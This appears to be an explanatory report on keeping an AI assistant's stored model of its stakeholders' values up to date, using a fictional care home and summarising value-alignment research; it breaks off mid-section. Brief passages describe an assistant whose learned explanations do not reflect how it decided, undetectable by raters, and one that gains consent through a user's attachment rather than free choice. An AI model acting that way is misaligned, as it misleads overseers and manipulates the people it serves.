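# Keeping an AI system's model of its stakeholders' values up to date

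## Why a system's picture of its stakeholders goes out of date

Value alignment is the field of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make systems act in line with what people care about. Some of this research has treated people's values as fixed, so that developers find out what users want, build it into the system and release it. This approach fits poorly with an assistant that serves the same people for months or years. Such an assistant stores what it has learned about them and uses it to decide what to offer, what to leave alone and whom to inform. Accurate information can become wrong within a year because the person has fallen ill, recovered or made up with an estranged son. Someone then has to check it with the person again, and each check takes time and requires them to reveal something about themselves.

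### Values, goals, preferences and stakeholders

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research literature and found that researchers use "value", "goal" and "preference" interchangeably for the thing a system should align with. They propose to distinguish the three by how general they are. A value is a general, lasting idea of what matters, such as privacy or independence, that guides choices in many situations. A goal is the form a value takes in a particular setting. For example, a woman who values independence may aim to wash without help. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as her preference for showering at eight rather than ten, and it reflects her values, her goals and the situation.

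The levels can change separately, so the distinction matters when keeping a record current. Someone who suddenly prefers ten o'clock may only have slept badly. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that different values can lead people to do the same thing, so an observer can't infer a person's values from behaviour alone.

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they use it. Tzeng and Dignum's list includes direct users, the managers who deploy a system, the people its decisions affect, vulnerable groups, policymakers and the wider population. McKinlay and colleagues found that most of the research concentrates on developers and users.

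An adaptive system changes how it behaves towards people during use, based on what it learns about them. The systems discussed here keep a stakeholder model, which is a stored estimate of who the stakeholders are, what they value and how those values vary by context. The model might be a page of plain notes or a set of numerical weights. A stakeholder model is stale if it was right when made but no longer fits the person. A model that was wrong from the start has a different fault, though the two can look alike from outside. Stakeholder assessment means checking the model against fresh evidence from or about the people concerned.

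### An invented case: the care-home assistant

This report's running example is a fictional care home with forty residents. The home installs an AI assistant that speaks through a unit in each bedroom and a tablet at the nurses' station. It reminds residents about medicines and meals, chats with them, answers messages from relatives and writes a summary for the nurse at each change of shift. One resident, Mrs Pryce, is 84 and moved in after a fall. Her daughter Helen messages the assistant most evenings. On the day Mrs Pryce arrived, a member of staff sat with her for an hour and entered the first version of her stakeholder model, recording that she values her privacy and independence and wants Helen to know how her health is.

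The word "privacy" alone gives the assistant almost no guidance. When the assistant is talking to Mrs Pryce, privacy concerns when it listens and what it says aloud. It turns the microphone off while she washes, and it holds a reminder about incontinence pads until the neighbour has left the room. When Helen writes, privacy concerns what the assistant passes on. It may tell her that her mother has a chest infection, but not what her mother said last night about the will. The nurse, by contrast, needs to know about every fall and every refused tablet, and withholding these for the sake of privacy would put Mrs Pryce in danger. Privacy still requires that the nurse's summary stick to matters of care and reach only the staff who look after Mrs Pryce.

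Value contextualisation means working out what an abstract value requires in a given situation, in terms a system can act on. McKinlay and colleagues give the example of a social care robot that deals with a patient, a care professional and a family member, and may have to change its behaviour as it moves from one room to the next.

An obvious approach is to write the rules down in advance. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a rule that doctors must not share a patient's records with anyone else unless the patient consents. Such a rule is transparent and gives consistent results, but it doesn't account for how much privacy matters to different patients or what happens if the doctor stays silent, and each exception requires another rule. Tzeng and Dignum add that a concrete version of a value that works today can become outdated later. This suggests checking the specific rules for staleness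 before the values behind them. Mrs Pryce may value privacy for the rest of her life, even as the rules that staff derived from it on her first afternoon gradually become outdated.

### Two stages and three speeds of change

McKinlay and colleagues offer the fullest account of why this happens. They searched the academic database Scopus for English-language computer science papers up to November 2023 and found 734. After screening these and following up bibliographies, they had 172. They labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, and in the full text of 85 chosen for their focus on building systems rather than on governance or the moral status of machines. They created the labels as they read, then grouped them into themes.

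One person did all the coding, so nobody can say how far another team would have arrived at the same six themes. The authors acknowledge that their perspective is mainly Western and that their search closed before the surge of work on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They looked at some later papers and judged them consistent with the analysis, but did not repeat the review.

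They used the themes to describe alignment as a process with two stages. In *identification and operationalisation*, people express what they value, somebody reconciles their differences, and the system's designers turn the result into something that can steer decisions in context. The hour with Mrs Pryce on her first day is part of this stage. *Calibration* follows and continues for as long as the system runs. It uses evaluation, feedback and adjustment to find and correct mismatches between the system and its stakeholders' values. Work can move back and forth between the stages. For example, calibration may reveal that nobody consulted a night nurse, which sends the designers back to identification.

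The paper predicts that any system without calibration will eventually become misaligned, yet it found that research had neglected calibration. The studies with human participants mostly concerned how to model people's values in the first place.

Calibration is necessary because the values relevant to a system change over time. The authors call this value dynamism and describe it at three speeds.

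Context changes fastest, sometimes between one decision and the next. When the care robot leaves the patient's room and meets her daughter in the corridor ten seconds later, what people's values require has changed, though the values themselves haven't. Asking Mrs Pryce more questions every month would help little with this. The assistant needs a model that already distinguishes Helen from the nurse, and a reliable way to detect which of them it is dealing with. McKinlay and colleagues rate this among the hardest parts of alignment because contexts vary so much and change so unpredictably.

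Stakeholders and their priorities change more slowly. The paper describes a social media user who at first wants entertainment and gets it from their feed. Later, the user decides to be more careful about time online and prioritizes mental health. The recommendation software has not malfunctioned, and the user may still click on the entertaining items, but the software is no longer aligned with the user. In the care home, Mrs Pryce might want Helen to know everything about her health in the first month but resent this a year later. The stakeholders themselves can also change, as when a resident dies, a son takes over from a daughter as the main contact, or an agency replaces half the night staff.

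Change in society takes years, decades or centuries. The paper borrows the example of duelling, which was once a proper response to an insult and is now a crime in many countries. People still understand honour as a value, but the conduct it calls for has changed. For change on this scale, the paper recommends keeping the system replaceable. An organisation should be able to alter or remove it, and should avoid building it so deeply into daily work that removal becomes impractical. The paper cites the amount of old software still in use as a reason not to take replaceability for granted.

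So only the middle speed calls for regular reassessment of particular people, and it is also the easiest to misread. Suppose Mrs Pryce asks the assistant one evening not to tell Helen about a stumble. She may have changed her mind about what Helen should know, or she may just not want to worry Helen before she flies out on holiday in the morning. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but withholds something from a client during a negotiation on a manager's instruction. People make such short-term compromises but tend to return to their values over time, so a single departure is weak evidence that their values have changed.

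McKinlay and colleagues conclude that a system's understanding of its stakeholders needs regular assessment, but write that how regular "is not clear". They name two considerations against doing it often: the user's privacy and the cognitive demands on the user. Their discussion of evaluation also leaves open how often to assess and what to do once misalignment is found. They reviewed other people's papers and took no measurements of their own. They don't report how fast people's priorities change or how much each question burdens the user, and they don't compare schedules. The review is good evidence of what researchers had and had not studied by late 2023, but measured rates of change have to come from elsewhere, mostly from outside AI research.

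### Whether any fixed record of values can last

McKinlay and colleagues think a model goes out of date mainly because people and circumstances change, though they also warn that AI systems may alter people's values. Spizzirri (2026) makes that influence central in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that any fixed encoding of values will eventually stop fitting the world because the system's own operation changes the world. If he is right, an AI system in a care home would end up with an outdated model of the residents' values even if the residents never changed their minds unprompted.

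Spizzirri builds the argument from three philosophical problems. David Hume observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. The assistant logs that Mrs Pryce goes to the singing group every Thursday, but the entry would be the same whether she loves music or cannot bring herself to refuse the neighbour who collects her. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale on which to rank them. When Mrs Pryce wants to bathe alone, her independence and safety have no common scale either, so any number used to weigh one against the other is somebody's decision. The third problem extends the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969 as the difficulty of working out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Spizzirri argues that a system cannot anticipate what will matter in circumstances it has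 not yet brought about.

He grants that each problem has partial remedies, but the remedies interfere with each other. Learning values from behaviour works if the data converge on something consistent, and Berlin argues that they need not. Weighting competing values requires grounds for the weights, which behaviour cannot provide. Both remedies assume that the concepts involved will not change.

Engineers already know that a system can meet data unlike its training data, and they correct for it by retraining. Spizzirri describes a different problem, in which one concept splits into two. An assistant learns to obtain consent before it acts, at a time when consent means that the user says yes. As the assistant becomes part of her daily life, the user forms a bond with it and starts agreeing to things she would have refused from a stranger. Explicit approval and uninfluenced choice used to go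 together, but now she can give the first without the second. Mrs Pryce is a plausible example. After a year of nightly conversation, she says yes to most of what the assistant suggests because it keeps her company. The assistant still asks before it shares anything, but the stored rule no longer protects her because it covers only approval.

Some evidence supports the premise that assistants change the people who use them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. These are changes of opinion on particular subjects. They fall well short of showing that concepts such as consent divide in use, a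 claim for which Spizzirri relies on worked examples.

The examples show that a fixed encoding can fail in this way without anyone who follows it noticing, but not that every encoding will fail, how soon, or whether the misfit will be large enough to hurt anyone. Some systems, such as the robot vacuum cleaners Tzeng and Dignum mention, have little to do with the values of the people around them. Spizzirri's position has also narrowed. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Spizzirri criticised every method that optimises towards a formal statement of values. In the revised version, Spizzirri attributes the fault to closure, meaning that both the system's target and the concepts it uses to interpret the target are fixed, and accepts that "tool systems", unlike autonomous ones, can manage with a correct specification, monitoring and containment. The care-home assistant does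 not fit neatly into either category. Its tasks are limited and a nurse reads its summaries, but it also works alongside people for years and gains their trust, which is the mechanism in the consent example.

Spizzirri's argument leaves more room for periodic revision than its title suggests. The first version calls continual learning "a moving trap". In the revised version, he concedes that retraining every hour instead of every month makes a specification less stale, but objects that it is still fixed between updates. His alternative is an "open" specification that responds continuously to people's moral reasoning, with no interval between updates, though he concedes that critics may fairly call this a placeholder for a solution. His objection to periodic updates is about what kind of thing a specification is, but a care home has to worry about the size of the error, and a model of Mrs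 Pryce that is a week out of date is very different from one that is two years out of date.

Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, show how the size of the error depends on the rate of updating. They represent a user's values as a point V in a space with many axes, and the assistant's model of them as a second point M. At each step the model moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user:

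M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

Now let the user's values drift at a steady speed v. Each step adds v to the gap between V and M, while updating removes λ times whatever the gap is. The gap settles where the two amounts are equal, so that

gap = v / λ

The gap never closes while the drift continues, which illustrates Spizzirri's point numerically, but whoever sets the update rate controls the gap's size. With the default settings, a drift of 0.002 per step and an update rate λ of 0.1, the formula gives a gap of 0.02 on axes that run from −1 to 1. Updating at a tenth of that rate increases the gap to 0.2. With no updating, as in a fixed encoding, the gap grows without limit.

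In the same equations, the assistant's model also influences the user's values, since a person who relies on an assistant built around her old values will tend to stay near them. Tomašev and colleagues measure the harm as the distance between the values she holds and those that would best suit her present circumstances. By their formula, that distance is 0.04 when the assistant has no influence on her, 0.08 at the default influence, and 0.44 if the assistant also updates at a tenth of the default rate. Slow revision in this model therefore makes the assistant less accurate and the user less able to adapt.

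These figures come from a simulation with assumed speeds, and none of them describes real people. The simulated assistant observes the user's values exactly at every step, without burdening the user. A real assistant has to ask or infer from behaviour, so raising λ means taking more of the person's time and having them disclose more. The formula shows why a care home would want to update often, but the two considerations that McKinlay and colleagues name prevent it from updating all the time.

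The simulation also keeps its axes fixed. Values can move along them, but no new axis ever appears, and Spizzirri's split concepts would require something like a new axis. His objection still applies here, and also to some practical schemes for revision. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method in which developers model the preferences of a jury of people, let the modelled jurors vote on what the AI should do, and update the jury by periodically asking new participants a small subset of the original questions. This is an efficient way to follow a society whose answers are changing, but it is less suited to detecting when a question no longer measures what it was written to measure.

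Spizzirri says that new preference data will not help, because people give it in the old vocabulary. This is true of a fixed questionnaire but much less so of a conversation, where people can object to the terms, and Spizzirri himself describes manipulated consent in ordinary English. His other main example is harder to answer. A system may learn to give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its decision, and the people who rate the explanations cannot reliably tell. Asking them more often, or in better words, would not reveal the fault.

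If Mrs Pryce filled in the form from her first afternoon again every year, she would still say she is happy for the assistant to share what she agrees to. Her answer would be up to date, but it wouldn't show that the way she comes to agree has changed. Finding that out would take a question that isn't on the form, or a nurse who had noticed how rarely she now says no.

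## Building the first model: whose values, in which contexts, from what evidence

The staff member who sat with Mrs Pryce on her first afternoon recorded three short entries, on privacy, independence and telling Helen about her health. All three may be true, but a colleague who reads them a year later cannot tell which situations Mrs Pryce had in mind, what reasons she gave, or whether Helen was sitting beside her at the time. The entries also leave out everyone else the assistant affects, so a first assessment should begin by listing those people.

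### A register of the people affected

Value sensitive design is a tradition of building technology around human values from the start. As Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, its practitioners distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely use it but are affected by it. In the care home, the direct stakeholders are the residents, the nurses who read the summaries and the relatives who send messages. Indirect stakeholders include the neighbour whose voice reaches Mrs Pryce's bedroom unit through an open door, and the family doctor who acts on information from the nurse.

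The same tradition defines stakeholders by role, which is enough for designing a product. Running one for years also requires names and dates, because the people in those roles change. A workable register lists each person by name, with their role, how the assistant affects them, who speaks for them if they cannot speak for themselves, and the dates they arrived and left.

The dates matter because a group's values can shift even when no individual's values change. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) study groups in which people and organisations act through software agents. They define norms as the group's shared expectations, and equilibrium as the state in which those norms fit the members' values. The equilibrium may not last, because members join and leave, and outside events such as new regulations change the norms.

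Suppose the forty residents vote 26 to 14 to let the assistant greet people by name in the lounge. Over the next year, ten of the 26 supporters die or move away, and the ten people who take their rooms all dislike the idea. Residents now oppose the rule 24 to 16. A researcher who interviewed the thirty original residents who remain would find that none had changed their mind, and might conclude that the rule was still sound. The register would show that ten current residents had never been asked about it.

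Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research agenda and report no measurements. They list as an open problem how large and lasting a mismatch must be before a group should revise its norms, so a care home has no published figure for how much turnover should lead to a new vote.

### Identify, estimate, aggregate

Once the register exists, the home has to find out what the people on it value. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls this value inference and divides it into three steps: identifying which values are relevant to a context, estimating how each person ranks those values, and aggregating the rankings into one for the group.

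Keeping the steps apart makes mistakes easier to trace. Liscio and colleagues imagine Amber, a participant in an online consultation about COVID-19 rules, whose estimated values are very different from the group's. If the list of values lacks something she cares about, the organisers must go back to identification. If the software misread what she wrote, the fault is in estimation. If Amber denies that she differs from the others, the organisers should look at how they combined the answers. Similarly, if the assistant keeps offering Mrs Pryce conversation when she wants to be left alone, staff can check whether "quiet" was ever on the list before they conclude that she has changed.

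Most of the assistant's decisions concern only one resident, so it doesn't need to aggregate different residents' values to make them. What Helen may hear about her mother's health doesn't depend on what other residents tell their children. The assistant does need to aggregate values in a shared room, because it can behave in only one way there at a time.

Combining people's answers involves an ethical choice. Suppose residents rate from 0 to 10 how freely the assistant should join in conversation in the lounge, and thirty answer 8 while ten answer 0. What Liscio and colleagues call a utilitarian consensus lies closest to the majority, which here gives 8. An egalitarian consensus minimizes the largest distance from any one person's answer, which gives 4, even though no resident chose it. When answers cluster like this, Liscio and colleagues recommend computing more than one consensus. A home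 with two lounges could then let the assistant talk in one and keep it silent in the other.

Liscio and colleagues point out that a single false answer can move the egalitarian rule's result a long way. If 39 residents say 8 and one truthfully says 6, the midpoint is 7. If that one resident says 0 to get a quieter room, the midpoint drops to 4. Staff who use the rule should talk to whoever gave the most extreme answer before acting on the result.

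### Finding the values in documents

Psychologists and ethicists have drawn up lists of values meant to apply everywhere. A widely used list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz has ten values, including security, tradition and self-direction. Asking Mrs Pryce whether she ranks security above self-direction would probably puzzle her, and her answer would not settle whether the assistant should wake a nurse. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, argue that practical decisions need values defined for a specific context, and they developed a procedure called Axies for finding such values in what people have written.

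A small group of annotators, three in the reported trials, first read opinions separately. Software turns each opinion into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then shows each annotator the opinion least like those the group has already seen. The annotator notes the value behind it and some keywords, and stops when a long run of new opinions adds nothing. The annotators then meet to merge their lists. The software presents the most similar values, a pair at a time, and the group decides whether to merge them, reword them or keep both. Finally, the group writes a defining goal for each value, which states what a person who holds it is trying to achieve.

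Two groups tried this on Dutch citizens' opinions, 59,461 about lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 about local energy policy. One citizen who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." One group's COVID-19 list included mental health, with loneliness among its keywords. Reading took each annotator a little over an hour and merging took the group about two, so each list of nine to fourteen values took about nine hours of annotators' time. The citizens had already answered the survey and didn't have to do anything more. Two policy experts rated the lists more useful than Schwartz's for decisions in their own context.

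Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah (2022) add in *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, a short summary of the work, that laypeople who labelled opinions with the Axies values agreed with one another more than those who used the general list. They also acknowledge that the software's contribution has yet to be tested against a group that reads without it. The annotators were all researchers who worked on values, so care staff might find the task harder.

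A care home probably doesn't need the software, because it has hundreds of documents, not tens of thousands. Two or three staff could read the complaints, minutes of residents' meetings and letters from families, each list the values they find, and compare their lists. The larger problem is that this captures only the values of people who write or whose words somebody writes down. A resident with advanced dementia may appear in the documents only through her son's complaints. The 2023 paper on value inference makes a related criticism of Axies, that experts identify the values while stakeholders take part only passively.

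### Finding the values in workshops

Ziegfeld and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, asked people directly. They studied Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition with sudden flare-ups. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up and advises the patient to manage at home, take medication or contact a professional. It can burden the health service by sending patients to the doctor too readily, or harm patients by waiting too long to do so.

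The researchers first met three healthcare professionals and two patients, and turned the dilemmas they described into three short illustrated stories. Three colleagues from the institute then spent two hours discussing how the app should behave in each story and why. They wrote down their thoughts alone for five minutes before anyone spoke, so that confident participants would not steer the discussion. The researchers drew ten values from the discussion, including patient autonomy, fairness, privacy and pressure on healthcare.

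Participants found it hard to name values. They gave examples instead, which the facilitator put into value terms and, where possible, checked with them. Mrs Pryce, too, is more likely to talk about a carer who walked in without knocking than to mention privacy, so whoever writes "privacy" on her form is interpreting her and should check the word with her.

A second workshop lasted two and a half hours and turned values into limits on behaviour. Its participants were a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD. The researchers had used the medical literature to break three of the values into measurable parts, such as pain and stress for well-being. The participants picked the most important parts, ranked them on a board, and placed coloured chips along five-point scales to show which advice was acceptable at each level. They immediately noticed that there was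 no card for shortness of breath, which matters more than pain in COPD, so they made one. They also agreed that when the scales pointed to different advice, the app should follow the most cautious.

The sessions took 13.5 hours of participants' time, excluding the earlier focus group. The limits they produced are much closer than a list of values to something a system can use. But they come from three people, only one of them a patient, and are meant as a demonstration of the method. In the care home, a similar session could bring together residents, a night nurse and a relative to discuss what the assistant should do when it hears someone crying at two in the morning. Their answers would give the home a starting point, but it would still need to ask Mrs Pryce what she would want.

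Participants' answers also depended on things they took for granted. They gave little weight to shortages of staff and medicine because such shortages are uncommon in COPD care, and one said cancer care would be quite different. Ziegfeld and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions down. This also helps with reassessment, because later staff can see which changes in circumstances would make the answers unreliable.

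### From a value to a requirement

In the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy, a general value leads to norms for a particular domain, and each norm leads to concrete design requirements. Ziegfeld and colleagues illustrate this with well-being, from which they derive the norm of reducing flare-ups, and then an app that calculates flare-up risk.

For Mrs Pryce, the home might start with independence. In conversation she says she hates people rushing in to help with things she can manage, especially when she gets up at night. The norm could be that she gets out of bed by herself unless she needs or wants help. If the home has fitted a sensor to her bed, the requirement could be that the assistant stays silent for ten minutes after she gets up, then quietly asks whether she would like someone to come, and calls the night nurse if she hasn't answered within a minute.

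The ten minutes are based on how long she takes to get to the bathroom and back, and a bad hip could make that figure wrong within weeks. The norm would need revising if she became afraid of falling and wanted company every time. A reviewer who has all three levels on record can correct the figure or the norm without reconsidering what she values.

The hierarchy doesn't settle what to do when independence conflicts with safety, or when circumstances change from one night to the next. *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal method for such cases using argumentation, a branch of logic in which a claim stands if it can withstand the counterarguments. A CAVA model links values to observable features of the situation and records which outcomes each value favours and which value takes priority. The system uses this information to build arguments for its options. It chooses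 the option whose argument survives, and that argument also explains the decision.

The paper's example is a garden sprinkler that must keep plants watered without wasting water. In Mrs Pryce's case, the values are independence and safety, and the features might be whether she gets up unaided and how quickly help would reach her if she fell. By default, independence takes priority and the assistant waits.

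A context in CAVA is a set of changes to this model and the conditions that switch them on. Suppose staff add a context for nights when Mrs Pryce has taken a new sedative, which gives safety priority and has the assistant call the nurse as soon as she sits up. They add a second context for nights when she has taken the sedative and a carer is already in the room, which gives independence priority again. On nights when both contexts apply, they conflict. CAVA follows the second because it is more specific, with all the conditions of the first plus one more.

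That rule works only when one set of conditions contains the other. Suppose staff also enter a context for nights when Mrs Pryce has asked to be left alone, and rank independence first in it. If she takes the sedative and asks to be left alone, neither context is more specific, and CAVA's operation for combining contexts is undefined. Somebody has to decide what should happen and write a context for that combination. Because the model is written out, staff can look for such clashes while entering the rules instead of discovering them while the system is in use. The sprinkler example shows how the logic works, but it isn't evidence of how well care staff could write or maintain these rules.

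### Learning priorities from choices

Staff have to enter CAVA's priorities by hand, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have been developing ways for a system to learn priorities from examples. They separate the grounding of a value, which specifies how well an option serves it (e.g. what counts as safe), from a person's value system, which is the weight the person gives to each value (e.g. how much safety matters to them).

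Their models score an option by multiplying how well it serves each value by the value's weight and adding up the results. Say that showering alone scores 0.9 for independence and 0.3 for safety, while showering with a carer scores 0.2 and 0.8. If Mrs Pryce gives independence a weight of w and safety the remaining 1 − w, then

alone = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

with a carer = 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.6w

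The two are equal when w is about 0.42. If she showers alone, the system can infer only that her w is between 0.42 and 1. Another choice can narrow the range. Suppose that walking downstairs alone scores 0.8 for independence and 0.1 for safety, and walking down on a carer's arm scores 0.3 and 0.9. These options score equally when w is about 0.62, so if she takes the carer's arm, her w must be between 0.42 and 0.62.

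*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole group. Its algorithm asks each member which of two courses of action serves a given value better, and which of the two the member prefers overall. It uses the answers to learn one grounding for everybody and several sets of weights, and assigns each member to the set that fits best. In tests on simulated people, the learned weights reproduced 97% of members' preferences on comparisons held back for testing in a firefighting scenario with five value systems. They reproduced 91% in a driving scenario with fourteen value systems, although the algorithm sorted everyone there into only four to six groups.

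A care home could use such groups as a first guess about a new resident and replace that guess as soon as she has spoken for herself. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. That may not be true of privacy, since one resident may mind being overheard while another doesn't care who hears her but objects to anyone writing down what she says. A system that gave privacy the same grounding for both would attribute the difference to weights and get at least one of them wrong.

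The weights can also depend on the situation. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) propose learning separate weights for separate contexts, since a traveller may choose a route differently on holiday and on business. They suggest keeping the contexts readable and limiting their number, since nobody's priorities differ between 9:00 and 9:01. They had not yet built or tested the design, but the advice applies equally to a written record. For Mrs Pryce, "at night", "while washing" and "when Helen asks" may cover most of what the assistant needs.

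### Reasons, choices and behaviour as evidence

The shower calculation relied on scores that Mrs Pryce never saw. Perhaps she showers alone because one of the carers is rough, or because the water has gone cold by the time anyone comes. Her choice would then have nothing to do with independence, and the system would have learned a precise weight for independence from irrelevant evidence. Watching her for longer might not reveal the mistake, because she would go on showering alone for the same reason.

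Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a person's goals from their actions, have long known about this problem. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as ill-posed because many sets of goals would produce the same behaviour. They also found that learning how much weight a person gives each value is harder when the values are correlated. If every safer option in the care home is also less private, a resident's choices cannot show whether she is seeking safety or is indifferent to privacy. People also act out of habit and make mistakes, so an observer has to guess how rational someone is being before inferring what they want.

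Asking people is an easier way to find out. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) examines how much their stated reasons help. It extends an experiment first reported in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert and colleagues, 2022). The data came from a 2020 consultation in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants could also write reasons for their choices, and annotators marked the values these reasons expressed. The researchers focused on five of the values, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination.

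They estimated each person's ranking of the five values in several ways. One method used only choices, scoring each value by the total points the person had given to the policies it was relevant to. Another used only reasons, counting how often the person mentioned each value. A combined method started from the choices but followed the reasons wherever the two conflicted. Giving priority to reasons rests on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If so, a value behind a considered choice should appear in the person's explanation of that choice.

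Two evaluators then read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Estimates that combined choices and reasons came 2.64 times closer to the evaluators' judgements than estimates from choices alone. Reasons alone performed almost as well as the combination. The researchers say this needs confirming on other data.

The result supports asking people for their reasons, but it probably makes choices look less informative than they are. The researchers had classed cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so it received all 100 points however a person divided them, and the choices-only method had to rank it first or joint first for everybody. The evaluators had also read the reasons, which favours methods that use them. Where both evaluators judged the same pair of values for the same person, they agreed in only 122 of 269 cases, and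 the main comparison uses just those 122. The researchers did not ask participants whether the rankings were right, though they say this would have been the best test.

Choices are also sometimes the only evidence available, since 500 of the 1,376 participants gave no reasons. In the care home, some residents can't explain their choices. If a woman with advanced dementia pushes the tablet away every afternoon, staff should take that seriously as evidence that something about it bothers her. But they would need stronger grounds to record that she values privacy, such as what her family remembers or how she responds when they move the tablet out of sight.

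People's stated reasons can also be unreliable. Some psychologists hold that moral judgements come mostly from quick intuition, in which case people may put together their explanations afterwards. One proposition in Liscio's dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, is that people construct their value preferences when they decide. If so, the question and the setting help shape the answer, which is one reason the same person may answer differently next week. This is a particular problem for general questionnaires. Liscio and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that asking people directly to rank their values often produces incomplete and hypothetical answers, and they suggest asking what led someone to a particular action.

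For the assistant or a carer, this means asking about a real choice soon after the person makes it. "Was there a reason you asked the carer to wait outside this morning?" is easier to answer than a question about how much independence matters, and it gives staff both the choice and the reason for it.

What people say and what they do will sometimes conflict. Mrs Pryce may say that she wants to do everything herself and yet ring for help each evening. Liscio and colleagues (2024) suggest two explanations: the system has misunderstood what she said, or her words and actions really do conflict. Either is a reason to ask her again. They also tested whether to start with the people whose choices and reasons diverged most. Correcting the system's reading of those people's reasons improved its estimates for other participants no more than correcting a random selection did. The test did not measure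 how much the corrections helped the people who made them, which is what matters most when the assistant has misread Mrs Pryce.

### What to write down

This information is useful later only if it is recorded. In Axies, annotators store a value as a name, some keywords and a defining goal, which prevents the next reader from filling in their own meaning of "independence". CAVA shows why an entry should also state the conditions under which a rule applies, and the COPD workshops show why it should note assumptions. An entry for Mrs Pryce that draws on all three might look like this.

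| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Independence: doing for herself whatever she can manage. Keywords: getting up, washing, "don't fuss" |
| Context | Getting out of bed at night, with no new medicines |
| Requirement | Stay silent for ten minutes, then offer help; call the nurse if she does not answer within a minute |
| Source | Her own explanation to a carer, alone, the morning after she sent the night nurse away |
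| Date | 4 March 2026 |
| Confidence | High for the value, which she confirmed when the carer read it back; low for the ten minutes, which staff estimated |
| Assumptions | She can reach the call button; a nurse is on her floor all night |
| Review if | She falls, starts a sedative, or repeatedly refuses or complains about the offer of help; night staffing changes |

The source field should record who supplied the information, how, and who else was present. A reason Mrs Pryce gave in her own words is better evidence than a pattern in the sensor data, and both are better than a guess based on what other residents want. A reviewer can also use the source to tell whether Mrs Pryce's values have changed or only the method of collecting the information. If the first entry came from her daughter and the second from Mrs Pryce herself, the entries may differ only because nobody had asked Mrs Pryce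 before.

Confidence needs a separate entry for each level of the hierarchy, because staff may be sure of the value but unsure of the number. Each entry can be in words, since a figure such as 0.8 would suggest more precision than any evidence in the care home could support, given how often two trained evaluators working from the same documents disagreed.

The review field saves work by listing the events that should send staff back to Mrs Pryce before the next scheduled conversation. Many of these events, such as a fall, a new prescription or a departure noted in the stakeholder register, already appear in the care home's records, so staff can notice them without asking extra questions. The field can't cover changes that leave no trace, such as a gradual loss of confidence on her feet.

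Putting the three original entries into this format shows how little the home knew. "Wants Helen to know how her health is" has no reason attached and no context, so it could cover a cold or a terminal diagnosis. If the member of staff had filled in the source field, they would have recorded that Helen drove her mother to the home that day and stayed for the whole hour.

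## Telling a change of values from noise in the answers

Suppose a carer asks Mrs Pryce again six months later, without her daughter Helen there, what Helen should be told about her mother's health. This time Mrs Pryce says Helen only needs to know about emergencies. She may have changed her mind. But she may have thought so from the start and not said it because Helen was in the room, or she may be annoyed with Helen this week, or she may have no settled view and say whatever comes to mind. If staff treat every different answer as a change in her values, the stakeholder model will follow her moods, but if they never do, it will become out of date.

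Many AI projects cannot tell a change of values from noise because they consult people only once. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers that described participatory projects. Of the 68 projects that had elicited people's preferences or values, 57 consulted people only once. A single answer doesn't show how much a person's answers vary when their values haven't changed. Measuring that variation requires asking the same people the same question several times, over a period too short for their values to change much.

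### How answers vary without a change of mind

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of chatbot replies. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched one set of such ratings for people who had scored the same exchange more than once. They found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases using categories from survey research.

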